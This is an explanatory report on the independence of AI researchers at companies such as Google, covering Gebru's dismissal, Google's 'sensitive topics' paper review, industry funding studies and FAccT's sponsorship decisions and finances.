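# Researcher independence at corporate AI labs after Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

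## Gebru's exit from Google and the company's part in AI ethics research

Companies carry out a large share of research on artificial intelligence (AI), including research into the harm that AI may do. Scientists who study such harm for a company can reach findings that their employer does not want published. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team and lost her job in December 2020, after managers told her to withdraw a research paper. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. The dispute started a wider debate about how independent researchers can be of the companies that employ them, fund their university work or sponsor their conferences.

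### The Ethical AI team and its paper

Margaret Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images in words, moved to Google in 2016 and set up a small group for "ethical AI research" in late 2017. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. Earlier that year she and Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had shown that commercial systems for guessing gender from a face worked almost perfectly on white men and badly on Black women.

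According to Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, the Ethical AI team grew to about a dozen people, including sociologists and anthropologists. It mainly did research but also tried to change products. It devised Model Cards, short documents recording where an algorithm performs well and where it fails, which Google's cloud division adopted. The team had more freedom than Google's other "responsible AI" groups, which were more closely tied to the company's business priorities. But publishing on AI ethics had been awkward at Google for years. Managers delayed the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning for months while they debated whether to enter the discussion, and Mitchell attended repeated meetings with lawyers about a paper on detecting smiles.

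In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of large language models. These programs learn to predict words from enormous collections of text, and one, BERT, already helped run Google's search engine. Bender had not, so the two started a paper together. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) surveyed existing work and reported no new experiments. They argued that ever larger models carry heavy environmental and financial costs, that they absorb prejudice from internet text too vast for anyone to document, and that their fluent output leads readers to see meaning where there is none. They wanted developers to weigh the costs first, collect only as much data as they could document, and explore research directions other than making models larger.

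### Two departures in three months

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, knew about the draft by October and told Gebru he would learn from reading it. A week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, ordered her to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it by 27 November. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections and told him to read it aloud but not hand it over. Gebru's notes record objections that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture of the technology. Gebru sent back six pages of answers.

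On Tuesday 1 December Gebru offered Kacholia to remove her name from the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for later papers. Otherwise she would leave after she had time to prepare her team. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the lab that housed her team, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents. Kacholia replied the following night that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects" and described parts of the mailing-list message as behaviour unfit for a Google manager.

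Dean gave the company's version to staff the next morning, in an email that Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, though Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and that Google respected "her decision to resign".

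Gebru's and Google's accounts overlap more than the dispute over the word "fired" suggests. Gebru wrote that she would leave at a later date if Google refused her terms. Google chose an earlier date and cited her conduct as a reason, which looks much more like dismissing her than accepting her notice.

Google's reasons for acting are harder to establish. The complaint about missing literature is weak, because the draft had 128 references and the conference's reviewers later accepted the paper. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) quotes Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, as saying that Google's reviewers had checked his submissions for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. The complaint about the deadline is stronger, although Gebru wrote that she had alerted the public relations and policy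 staff before drafting began and had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers. Her long-running conflict with management over the treatment of women and Black employees also played some part. Two weeks after her exit, she told MIT Technology Review that she did not think the outcome was "just about this paper".

The paper came out in March 2021 with no Google affiliation. A draft that VentureBeat obtained had listed Mitchell and three other Google researchers as authors. The published version omits those three and credits "Shmargaret Shmitchell", evidently a pseudonym for Mitchell.

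After Gebru's exit, Mitchell wrote a script to extract notes on alleged discrimination from her work email. Google locked her account in January because, according to a company statement in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (Kahn, 2021), thousands of files had been shared with outside accounts. It fired her on 19 February 2021. The stated grounds, given in full in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), were breaches of the code of conduct and of security policies, including the removal of confidential documents and "private data of other employees". Mitchell's lawyers said Google fired her after she had raised concerns about race and gender equity. Neither side attributed the firing to a research finding, so her case is poor evidence of censorship, whatever its effect on the team.

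In an open letter, supporters of Gebru had meanwhile denounced "unprecedented research censorship" (quoted in Gizmodo) and called on Google Research to strengthen its commitment to research integrity. By late March 2021, nearly 2,700 Google employees and over 4,300 other people had signed it (KTVZ, *Google wants to give researchers money*), almost all of them by mid-December. The remaining members of the Ethical AI team wrote separately to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that their research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests" (Fortune, 2020).

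### The parts of independence and the channels of influence

Researcher independence is the freedom to choose a question, to publish the findings, and to keep one's job or funding afterwards. A researcher can have one of these freedoms without the others. Gebru chose her question with her superiors' knowledge, and Dean had encouraged her to think about the drawbacks of language models. Google intervened at publication, and she lost her job after she contested the intervention. A professor with a company grant may be free to publish anything but unsure of getting a second grant.

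A company can affect all three freedoms through employment. Managers set priorities, decide who stays, and run pre-publication review, the internal approval staff need before submitting or publishing a paper. This is separate from peer review by a journal or conference. In 2020 Google added a further round of internal review for listed "sensitive topics". Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that a company with this power has no need to falsify anything. It can release the studies that suit it and withhold the rest, and outsiders cannot tell how many it has withheld.

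Many people already worked under such rules in 2020. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2020 Venue Overview* counts 503 Google affiliations at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest annual AI conference, about twice as many as for Stanford (250) or MIT (240). The count relies on paper metadata and is rough. Recruitment has since spread beyond computer science. In 2026 Google and the AI company Anthropic hired three economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*.

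Google also funds researchers it does not employ. A spokesperson told CNN Business in 2021 that the company had made over 6,500 academic and research grants in 15 years. One scheme offers early-career professors up to $60,000 without conditions. Recipients are free to publish, so any influence has to come from the choice of whom to fund. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection": a company picks, from a varied pool of honest scientists, those whose outlook already suits it, and then leaves them alone. The money helps those scientists publish and win promotion, and over time their outlook becomes more influential in the field. The mechanism is plausible and requires no misconduct. However, the best evidence for its effects comes from outside AI, in medicine, tobacco and soft drinks, where industry-funded studies have tended to favour the industry.

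Conference sponsorship involves much smaller sums. In 2020 Google and other Alphabet companies were among the $20,000 "platinum" and $10,000 "gold" sponsors of NeurIPS and of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The organisers of ICML (2020) credited sponsors with enabling students to attend and present. Sums of this size seem unlikely to buy influence over a conference's programme. Company staff could influence it more directly because they helped to run the events. According to the press release for NeurIPS (2020), the general chair was a Google Brain scientist and the program chair was a Facebook scientist. Sponsorship means more at a conference about the social effects of technology, such as the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which accepted the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and suspended Google as a sponsor in March 2021.

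### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the most cited attempt to measure company funding in AI ethics, appeared shortly before Gebru's exit. It compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco company programme to recruit sympathetic scientists. Mohamed Abdalla was a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa was at Harvard Medical School.

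The brothers took the computer science faculty lists of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley and kept the 267 professors on the research and tenure track, excluding emeritus staff. For each professor, they looked for any award or grant, at any point in the person's career, from 14 companies they classed as "Big Tech", including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. They recorded separately whether one of these companies had paid for part of the person's graduate or postdoctoral training, and whether the person had ever worked for one, including as an intern or consultant. Professors counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

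They relied on what professors had posted on their own websites. If a published CV listed no company award, they recorded "no". If the site gave too little information, they recorded "unknown" and left that person out of the headline percentage.

| Faculty group | Sample | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Share of whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
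| AI | 135 | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| AI ethics | 49 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

The share of all faculty who have ever taken company money could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 118 professors with unknown funding did, to 73%, if all of them did. For ethics faculty, the range is 39% to 71%. The 58% figure that made the paper famous represents 19 of the 33 ethics faculty whose funding is known.

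Readers have often overstated the ethics figure. VentureBeat applied it to all researchers at the four universities, reporting that nearly 60% had taken money from major technology companies. The brothers also overstated it when they wrote that 58% of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", because a single award ten years earlier was enough to put a professor in that group.

Ethics faculty had received company money at the same rate as AI faculty in general, a comparison that deserves more attention than it has had. The brothers included the AI group to check whether companies were simply paying for AI research of every kind, and the numbers fit that explanation well. Nothing in the data suggests that companies sought out ethicists in particular.

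Including graduate funding and past employment raises the shares to 84% of all faculty with known histories (125 of 148) and 97% of ethics faculty (32 of 33). This definition is very broad and would include Mohamed Abdalla himself, who disclosed an internship at Google. The brothers also searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on AI's social effects and found 17 pieces, ten of which had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to the companies.

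A researcher's tie to a company at some point in their career is weak evidence of who paid for a particular piece of work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) measured funding by paper, using the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Company funding appeared in 11% of papers in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These figures are lower bounds, since authors do not always acknowledge funders, and NeurIPS was missing from the database. They are consistent with the brothers' finding that about half the professors with known funding had taken company money at some time.

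The brothers said they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it would provoke, because colleagues who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research. The comparison put off some readers, and academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial" (Williams, 2021, *The paper has been very divisive*). The brothers conceded that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, that the damage from an algorithm is far harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking, and that four elite universities cannot represent all of academia. They also did not claim that the companies set out to influence scholars. Historians know what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits forced the industry to release its files, but no court had forced the technology companies to do the same. The closest evidence the brothers could cite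 in their final version was a set of leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

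## Google's "sensitive topics" review of research papers

The instruction to "strike a positive tone" came from one senior manager reviewing one paper in the summer of 2020. It became public on 23 December 2020, three weeks after Gebru's exit, when Reuters journalists Dave and Dastin reported that Google had tightened control over its scientists' papers. Their story, which also ran as Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), drew on internal web pages and correspondence, and on interviews with researchers. Google declined to comment on the story.

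### How the review worked

Google already had a standard review to check papers for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Eight current and former employees told Reuters that the "sensitive topics" process added another round of scrutiny.

Google's internal web pages instructed researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing a listed topic. The new round of review could therefore start before a paper existed, and the policy applied to the choice of research question as well as to publication. If a researcher dropped a project after consulting these teams, there would be no draft for a journalist to compare with a published version, so nobody outside Google can tell how often this happened.

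The list covered dozens of subjects, including the analysis of faces and sentiment, the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation, and any study of Google's own services for bias. It also included China, Iran, Israel, religion, COVID-19, the oil industry, insurance, telecoms, home security, location data, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend or personalise web content. Some of these subjects would be sensitive for any multinational company, but others, such as self-driving vehicles, location data and recommendation, were businesses of Google or its parent company, Alphabet. A research group set up to find harm in Google's products would have struggled to avoid the listed subjects.

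On an internal page for staff, Google justified the policy by saying that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Reputation was therefore one of the company's stated reasons for review, which matters for the later argument over what the reviewers were trying to protect.

Managers could also step in when a paper was nearly ready. The policy pages do not cover this stage, and Reuters learned of it from individual cases.

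Reuters could not date the page, but three current employees said the policy began in June 2020. Some later press accounts place it in December, when the story broke. A policy that began in June cannot have been a response to the dispute with Gebru. Reuters also could not establish whether her paper went through the new review, and the known facts of her case only partly fit the process. Gebru says she gave the policy and public relations staff early notice, which the rules asked of people working on listed topics. But the objections came weeks later from a vice president, which looks more like a late intervention by management.

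### Three papers before and after review

Dave and Dastin found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. Dean said that Google researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, among more than 1,000 projects. These figures don't show that such requests were rare, because Reuters could count only the cases that someone was willing to disclose.

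Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products each user sees, and YouTube, which Google owns, relies on them. A draft paper on these systems, which Reuters reviewed, included "concerns" that the technology can promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" and "insufficient diversity of content", and can lead to "political polarization". In correspondence that Reuters heard read aloud, the senior manager told the authors shortly before publication to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though without avoiding "the real challenges". The draft had mentioned YouTube, but a researcher later told the reviewers that the authors had "updated to remove all references to Google products".

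According to Reuters, the final publication instead says that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The July 2021 version shows a less complete reversal than this suggests. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) presents these three things, along with reducing addiction and polarisation, as objectives that earlier researchers wanted designers to adopt, which implies that the systems were falling short. For the first objective, it cites a work called *How Facebook and Google Accidentally Created a Perfect Ecosystem for Targeted Disinformation*. It also criticises companies for dealing with problems one at a time, often after they are widespread, and says that the most troubling side effects often come from feeds that scroll endlessly or play the next item automatically.

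So a good deal of criticism remained, at least by 2021, but the paper no longer discussed YouTube by name. It is largely a survey of how companies have modified big commercial recommenders, with examples from Facebook, Twitter, Spotify, Yahoo and Flipboard.

The version published in 2020 also left out the Google researchers who had worked on it, and Reuters could not determine why. The 2021 version adds two authors, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, whose names had been withheld from earlier versions "by determination of their employer", according to a footnote. The footnote does not name the employer, but it was almost certainly Google, since Reuters described the work as a Google paper.

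Removing Vendrov and Nixon as authors may have been the most harmful change. The three other authors came from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and the University of California, Berkeley, so readers could not know that employees of a company with one of the world's largest recommenders had helped to write a paper about recommenders. Google may have wanted to avoid seeming to endorse the paper, but the removal hid a conflict of interest.

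The evidence is much thinner for a December 2020 paper about AI and a foreign language. One source told Reuters that the paper had softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after a request from company reviewers. Reuters did not name the paper or describe the draft. It reported only that the published text mentions the use of Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, the need to "review and fix inaccurate translations".

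That phrase appears in a set of Persian language tests described in *ParsiNLU* (Khashabi, Cohan and colleagues, 2020), so this is probably the paper in question. Three of its 25 authors worked at Google. For part of the work, the researchers ran English test sentences through Google Translate and had experts correct the results. A later version reports that about 66% of the translated items in one set of tests needed some correction, and nearly the same share in another. If this is the right paper, readers can now learn from it how often Google Translate's output needed correcting, whatever the reviewers softened.

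*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2020) is the best documented of the three papers and the most important scientifically. Researchers from Google, OpenAI, Apple and three universities tested whether an outsider could recover a language model's training text just by using the model. They chose GPT-2, which OpenAI had released to the public. They had it generate 600,000 passages and ranked them by signs of memorisation, such as GPT-2 being far more confident about a passage than a smaller model was. They then picked 1,800 passages, searched for them on the web, and checked the likely matches against the original training data with OpenAI's help. GPT-2 had memorised 604 of the 1,800, including some that contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses.

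Internal correspondence showed that the researchers and Google's reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails, and one employee called the process a "long-haul". For its account of the changes, Reuters at first relied on a person familiar with the paper, who said a draft had described how such leaks could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. According to this person, the authors removed the discussion of these legal risks after the company's reviews.

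The paper as posted in December 2020 is consistent with that account. It does not discuss copyright infringement or European privacy law, although it still includes facts that would support such a discussion. The team recovered long stretches of source code word for word, including one file of 1,450 lines, but could almost never recover the accompanying authorship notices or terms of use, an omission whose legal significance would be obvious to a copyright lawyer.

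Google also publicised the finding on its research blog. In *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, Carlini (2020) described the leaks as a privacy risk and did not mention copyright or the law. He mentioned Google's software only as part of a remedy, recommending a privacy library for TensorFlow, the company's toolkit for building AI systems, or similar tools for other toolkits. Attacking a rival's model has an innocent explanation, since GPT-2 and the kind of web text it learned from were already public and the attack could do little harm. Carlini also wrote plainly that the weakness could affect all large language models.

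### Carlini's complaint

In February 2021 Reuters reported on an internal email of roughly 1,200 words that Carlini had sent to hundreds of colleagues on 8 February. It described what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. According to the Reuters report, carried by BusinessLIVE as *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*, the lawyers had required "negative-to-neutral" swaps, such as changing "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". They had also required the authors to delete references to Google technology, the words "breach" and "sensitive", and the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content. Carlini wrote that when a lawyer makes academics replace a word like "worrying" with something nicer, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in". He did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

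Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no issue with the paper's topics, but had found some legal terms used inaccurately and had edited the paper thoroughly as a result.

Carlini's email is strong evidence. He was a named author describing edits to his own work, and he sent his complaint to hundreds of people inside the company, some of whom could have contradicted him. But Reuters saw his description and not the marked-up drafts, and the published paper does not fully match that description. The paper still refers to "sensitive" content and "the dangers of memorization", and its abstract introduces the finding that larger models leak more with the word "Worryingly". Carlini's post on Google's blog also calls such leaks a possible "concern". The lawyers may have objected to these words only in certain sentences, or the authors may have won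 some of the arguments in those 100 emails.

### Legal caution or censorship?

Four staff researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of the harm technology might do. Mitchell said that if experts could not publish appropriate research, for reasons inconsistent with good peer review, the company had "a serious problem of censorship". Google's defenders can answer that any employer has to consider its legal exposure and may insist on accuracy in work published under its name. No single explanation fits all the known edits.

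| Edit | Evidence | Legal caution or accuracy | Protecting Google's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of copyright and privacy law removed | One person's account, consistent with the published paper | Explains it well | Also possible |
| "Breach" and "sensitive" removed | Carlini's email, though "sensitive" still appears | Explains it well | Also possible |
| "Dangers" changed to "risks", "concerns" to "considerations" | Carlini's email, though "dangers" still appears | Explains it poorly | Explains it well |
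| YouTube removed from the recommender paper | Draft and correspondence | Explains it poorly | Explains it well |
| Google authors left off the recommender paper | Footnote in the 2021 version | Explains it poorly | Explains it well |
| Mistakes by Google Translate played down | One source | Explains it poorly | Explains it well |

Google's explanation is most convincing for the legal terms. Under European data protection law, a "breach" of personal data can oblige a company to notify the authorities, and "sensitive" is commonly used for categories of data with special protection. A lawyer has good reason to stop scientists from using either word loosely. A lawyer would also worry if a paper by Google's own staff suggested that a language model might break the law, because a claimant could quote it in court against Google's models. None of this applies to "dangers", which has no legal meaning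 for a scientist to get wrong.

An edit can also be both legal caution and censorship. A company that removes a true finding because it might lead to a lawsuit has an understandable motive, but it still keeps the finding from readers. Mitchell's standard counts such edits as censorship, but it is too strict as a general rule. Peer reviewers do not ask about trade secrets either, and few people would call protecting them censorship.

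Readers lost very little from the wording changes that Carlini compared to Big Brother, since someone who learns that a model will recite a stranger's phone number does not need the word "dangers" to see the problem. They lost more when the copyright finding was removed, because it concerned a different group of people, those who had written the training text, and the researchers were the first to have evidence for it. Readers also lost something when YouTube and the names of Google employees were omitted, and they had no way of noticing.

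All three papers were still published, and the most awkward finding appeared in enough detail for other researchers to repeat the attack on other models. The team also reported that bigger models leak more, at a time when Google was building bigger models. That is hard to reconcile with a policy of suppressing bad news. It seems more likely that reviewers let researchers report a general problem with AI but resisted linking it to Google.

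In these three cases, Google's only claim of inaccuracy was that the training-data paper misused some legal terms, and no report describes a reviewer correcting a scientific error. The argument from accuracy rests instead on Gebru's paper. Dean told a staff meeting in February 2021 that Google wanted research on responsible AI, including its environmental impact. But he said it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures and Google's efforts to reduce emissions. Gebru replied that it was "a really bad look" for Google to be so defensive about a paper that many of its peer institutions had cited.

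Her answer does not meet the objection, because researchers can cite a wrong number many times. If Dean was right, the authors should have corrected the figure or added a reference, as authors routinely do during peer review. But a mistake of that kind does not explain an order to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Google had apparently also removed names from the recommender paper a few months earlier. Mitchell told Reuters through her lawyer that her own name came off Gebru's paper after a company order.

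### What Google changed in 2021

Dean had said in December 2020 that Google was working on its review process because "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome". His staff were more concerned with who held power over their work than with bureaucracy. In their letter that month, Google's AI researchers asked for new policies and for the removal from their management chain of Kacholia, who had ordered Gebru to retract her paper. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote, according to Fortune.

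Google responded more fully at the same staff meeting in February 2021. Reuters heard an hour-long recording of the meeting, and two sources confirmed its content. Dean conceded that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who had joined Google from Uber the previous September, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that self-critical research brings discomfort and that the company needed "to be comfortable with that discomfort".

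The practical change was a questionnaire to assess each project's risk and help scientists navigate the reviews. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said that teams were already testing it and that Google would introduce it everywhere by the end of June. She said most papers would need no extra vetting.

Google also put Marian Croak, one of its few Black vice presidents, in charge of ten teams working on subjects such as technology for disabled people and racial bias in algorithms. Croak told the meeting it would take time to address AI ethics researchers' concerns and repair the damage to Google's brand, and asked staff to hold her "fully responsible" for trying. Johnson said a consulting firm would assess racial equity across the AI organisation, the first audit of its kind there, and make recommendations "that are going to be pretty hard".

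A questionnaire could well clear up the confusion. Researchers would know earlier whether they faced extra review, and those working on uncontroversial subjects would be spared it. It would do much less to address Carlini's complaint, because he knew his paper was under review and objected to the changes lawyers could require. The measures reported from the meeting did not limit lawyers to points of law, let authors appeal to someone outside management, or give authors the names and methods of their reviewers, which Gebru had demanded in December.

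## Refusing Google's money: research grants and conference sponsorship

Academics outside Google could not change how the company reviewed its papers, but they could refuse its money, and a few did in the spring of 2021. The refusals cost Google almost nothing. The amounts the academics gave up varied, as did their reasons.

### Luke Stark's grant

Luke Stark, an assistant professor at Western University in Ontario, studies the social and ethical effects of AI. In late November 2020 he applied for a Google Research Scholar award, an unconditional grant for early-career professors. He told CNN Business that he had thought Google was building "a really strong, potentially industry-leading ethical AI team". Gebru lost her job within days, and Mitchell lost hers in February. On 10 March 2021 Google offered Stark the maximum award, $60,000.

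Stark talked to colleagues and then declined "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell" and their teammates. He wrote that he might work with Google Research again once its leaders had reflected on their decision, addressed the harm they had caused, and committed "in word and deed" to critical research and to products that support equity and justice. These conditions concern attitude more than procedure, and he did not ask for a specific change to pre-publication review, so it would be hard to say whether Google ever met them.

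He had proposed to study how companies were introducing AI that detects emotions. Google's list of sensitive topics for its own researchers included the analysis of faces and sentiment. The company was therefore willing to pay an outsider to research a subject that its staff could take up only after extra checks. One award is weak evidence about the others, but this one counts against the idea that Google used grants to steer scholars away from awkward topics.

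Stark said that many people cannot afford to turn down such money. He could, because his department had enough funding without the award. Google's spokesperson said he was the first person to refuse one of its grants. That count leaves out most objectors, since people who don't want Google's money have little reason to apply for it. One of them is Vijay Chidambaram, who studies storage systems at the University of Texas at Austin. He received $30,000 from Google in 2018 and said in 2021 that he could not take more "in good conscience".

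Hadas Kress-Gazit, a robotics professor at Cornell, and another academic boycotted an invitation-only online robotics event in March 2021 in protest at Google's actions. Kress-Gazit complained that nobody had even apologised to Gebru and Mitchell.

On 10 May, three groups that support under-represented researchers stopped accepting sponsorship from Google. In their joint statement, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell and April Christina Curley. They called Curley's departure a step backward for recruiting Black engineers. They also urged Google to allow "research that is critical of Google's products" and asked to meet its leaders. They did not disclose how much money they were giving up.

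Google risked damage to its reputation and recruitment. At a staff meeting, an employee asked Dean about outsiders who said they would now read Google's papers "with more skepticism". He replied that the way to regain trust was to keep publishing cutting-edge work, including on responsible AI. However, readers would still not know what reviewers had removed from those papers.

### FAccT suspends Google

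FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in early March 2021, a little over a week after Google fired Mitchell, a programme co-chair of that year's conference. Gebru had co-founded the conference, which Google had sponsored every year since it began in 2018.

Michael Ekstrand, a computer scientist at Boise State University and the conference's sponsorship co-chair, explained the decision to VentureBeat. FAccT's small governing body, the Executive Committee, had concluded that having Google as a sponsor "would not be in the best interests of the community" and would impede the conference's Strategic Plan. He told CNN Business that Gebru had taken no part in the decision.

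Ekstrand did not suggest that Google had interfered with the conference, and Google's sponsorship had not stopped FAccT's reviewers from accepting the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. The suspension makes more sense as a protest at how Google had treated two researchers than as a defence against influence over the programme.

FAccT's protest was also limited, as DeepMind, an AI lab also owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, remained a sponsor. Ekstrand told Times Higher Education that Google would be "on equal footing with any other organisation" when FAccT chose sponsors for 2022. The big technical conferences did not follow FAccT. ICML's president, John Langford, said ICML was "presently open for sponsorship" by Google, and NeurIPS said it would judge requests against guidelines set by that year's sponsorship chairs. NeurIPS was revising its policy because of another sponsor, Huawei, which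 had reportedly made a system for the Chinese authorities to detect Uighurs.

### The 2022 vote

For its 2022 conference, FAccT put proposed sponsors to its Steering Committee, the larger body of senior members, which rejected Google and Meta. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) lists the organisations that did pay.

| Sponsor in 2022 | Type | Amount | Share of total |
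|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, DeepMind, Sony AI | Company | $75,000 each | 20.5% each |
| Luminate | Foundation | $75,000 | 20.5% |
| Sloan | Foundation | $20,000 | 5.5% |
| MacArthur | Foundation | $10,000 | 2.7% |
| LG, Naver, Twitter | Company | $10,000 each | 2.7% each |
| Microsoft | Company | $5,000 | 1.4% |
| Total | | $365,000 | 100% |

Companies supplied 71% of the money. Without Luminate they would have supplied 90%.

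A fifth of the sponsorship thus came from Alphabet in the year that FAccT turned Google away. The vote did very little to make FAccT independent of Google's owner. It is easier to defend as a judgement on Google's conduct, since DeepMind had not employed Gebru or Mitchell. But FAccT would then need some way to judge the conduct of every other sponsor. Barocas and Hildebrandt acknowledged that the committee might end up rejecting only the companies that had recently been in the news, while accepting others much like them.

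### What the sponsors paid for

The Executive Committee had commissioned the review after a dispute among Steering Committee members in late 2021 and a letter of concern. It asked for serious consideration of a proposal to seek money only from foundations. Solon Barocas, who helped write the review, worked at Microsoft Research, part of a sponsor, and the review describes him as "himself conflicted". Mireille Hildebrandt held posts at universities in Brussels and Nijmegen.

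FAccT spent $786,500 in 2022. Sponsors covered 46% of that, and registration fees brought in $187,000. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society that runs the conference, added a one-off $223,000.

Barocas and Hildebrandt calculated that the essential parts of the conference cost $386,500, and that without sponsors it would have fallen nearly $200,000 short. Their total appears to be wrong, because the items they name add up to only $336,500. These are the venue ($96,500), streaming ($40,000), the online platform ($35,000), event management ($55,000) and ACM's fee ($110,000). The $50,000 difference is exactly the budget for invited speakers, which they class as inessential. The shortfall was therefore about $150,000, which ACM's one-off grant would have covered that year but not in later years.

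FAccT would have needed to raise 80% more from registration fees to cover its essential costs without other income. That increase would be hard on students and campaigners, but possible if company employees paid most of it.

Companies gave FAccT $260,000, and the conference spent $270,000 on travel support, accessibility grants, its diversity scholars and a community keynote. All contributions go into one fund, so nobody can trace a company's money to a particular student's flight. Still, the two sums were similar. Without company money, FAccT could probably have held a conference, but fewer people from poorer institutions and countries could have attended in person.

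### The case for and against sponsors

Barocas and Hildebrandt identify six risks of accepting sponsorship from companies or foundations. A sponsor could influence which questions researchers ask or how they present their results. It could gain respectability from the conference, put off people who don't want to appear to endorse it, or get an advantage in recruiting. Organizers who depend on a sponsor's money may also find it hard to refuse its demands.

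FAccT's rules deal best with direct interference. Sponsors have no say over papers, speakers or committees and cannot specify how FAccT spends their contributions. Reviewers and authors do not know each other's names. But sponsors can still benefit from the association. Microsoft's post announcing its return as a sponsor in 2024 presented the sponsorship as "underscoring our commitment to supporting research on responsible AI" and also advertised jobs. Holistic AI (2023), a sponsor of the previous year's conference, called FAccT a "grassroots event" that mirrored its own commitment to the ethical use of AI. These companies were buying legitimacy in a fairly ordinary way, and a disclaimer on FAccT's website does little to prevent it.

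Barocas and Hildebrandt argue for accepting sponsors by comparing sponsorship to a tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies. They would prefer actual taxation and public funding, but many countries do not provide enough. The comparison is weak because sponsors, unlike taxpayers, can withdraw their money when they dislike the research, and they receive a large logo and free conference places in return.

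Their doubts about foundations are more persuasive. Many foundations depend on fortunes made in industry, keep donors on their boards, and invest in the companies that a conference might want to avoid. FAccT would also compete for foundation grants with civil society groups, which often cannot take money from companies or governments. If a mainly academic conference drew funds away from those groups, it could harm independent criticism of technology more than corporate sponsorship would.

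Public money was scarce too. Klaudia Jaźwińska's survey of 25 leading computer science conferences found no non-profit or government science funder among the ten biggest sponsors. The US National Science Foundation supported five of the conferences, typically with grants of $15,000 to $25,000. FAccT would have needed at least eleven such grants to replace the money from its company sponsors in 2022.

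### Who decides

Barocas and Hildebrandt counted 18 people with company ties among the 72 Steering Committee members, including seven at Microsoft and four at Google or DeepMind. Two of the six Executive Committee members also had such ties. Executive Committee members had to disclose their funding and attest that they had received no instructions from an employer, but members of the Steering Committee, which voted on sponsors, did not have to do either.

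These numbers matter somewhat because of FAccT's voting rule. Under its current *Sponsorship Policy*, any two Steering Committee members can force a vote on a sponsor by objecting and providing evidence. FAccT then accepts the sponsor unless at least half the members plus one take part and most of the non-blank votes are against it.

The committee has 72 members, so its quorum is 37. If exactly 37 people vote and none leaves the ballot blank, 19 of them, about a quarter of the committee, can block a sponsor. If all 72 vote, it takes 37 votes to block one. If fewer than 37 vote, the Executive Committee decides, and the sponsor is accepted unless a majority there votes to decline.

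Under this rule, a sponsor's supporters can sometimes help it more by not voting. Suppose 30 members oppose a sponsor and 10 support it. If all of them vote, the sponsor loses 30 to 10. If the 10 supporters don't vote, there is no quorum, and four of the six Executive Committee members must oppose the sponsor to keep it out.

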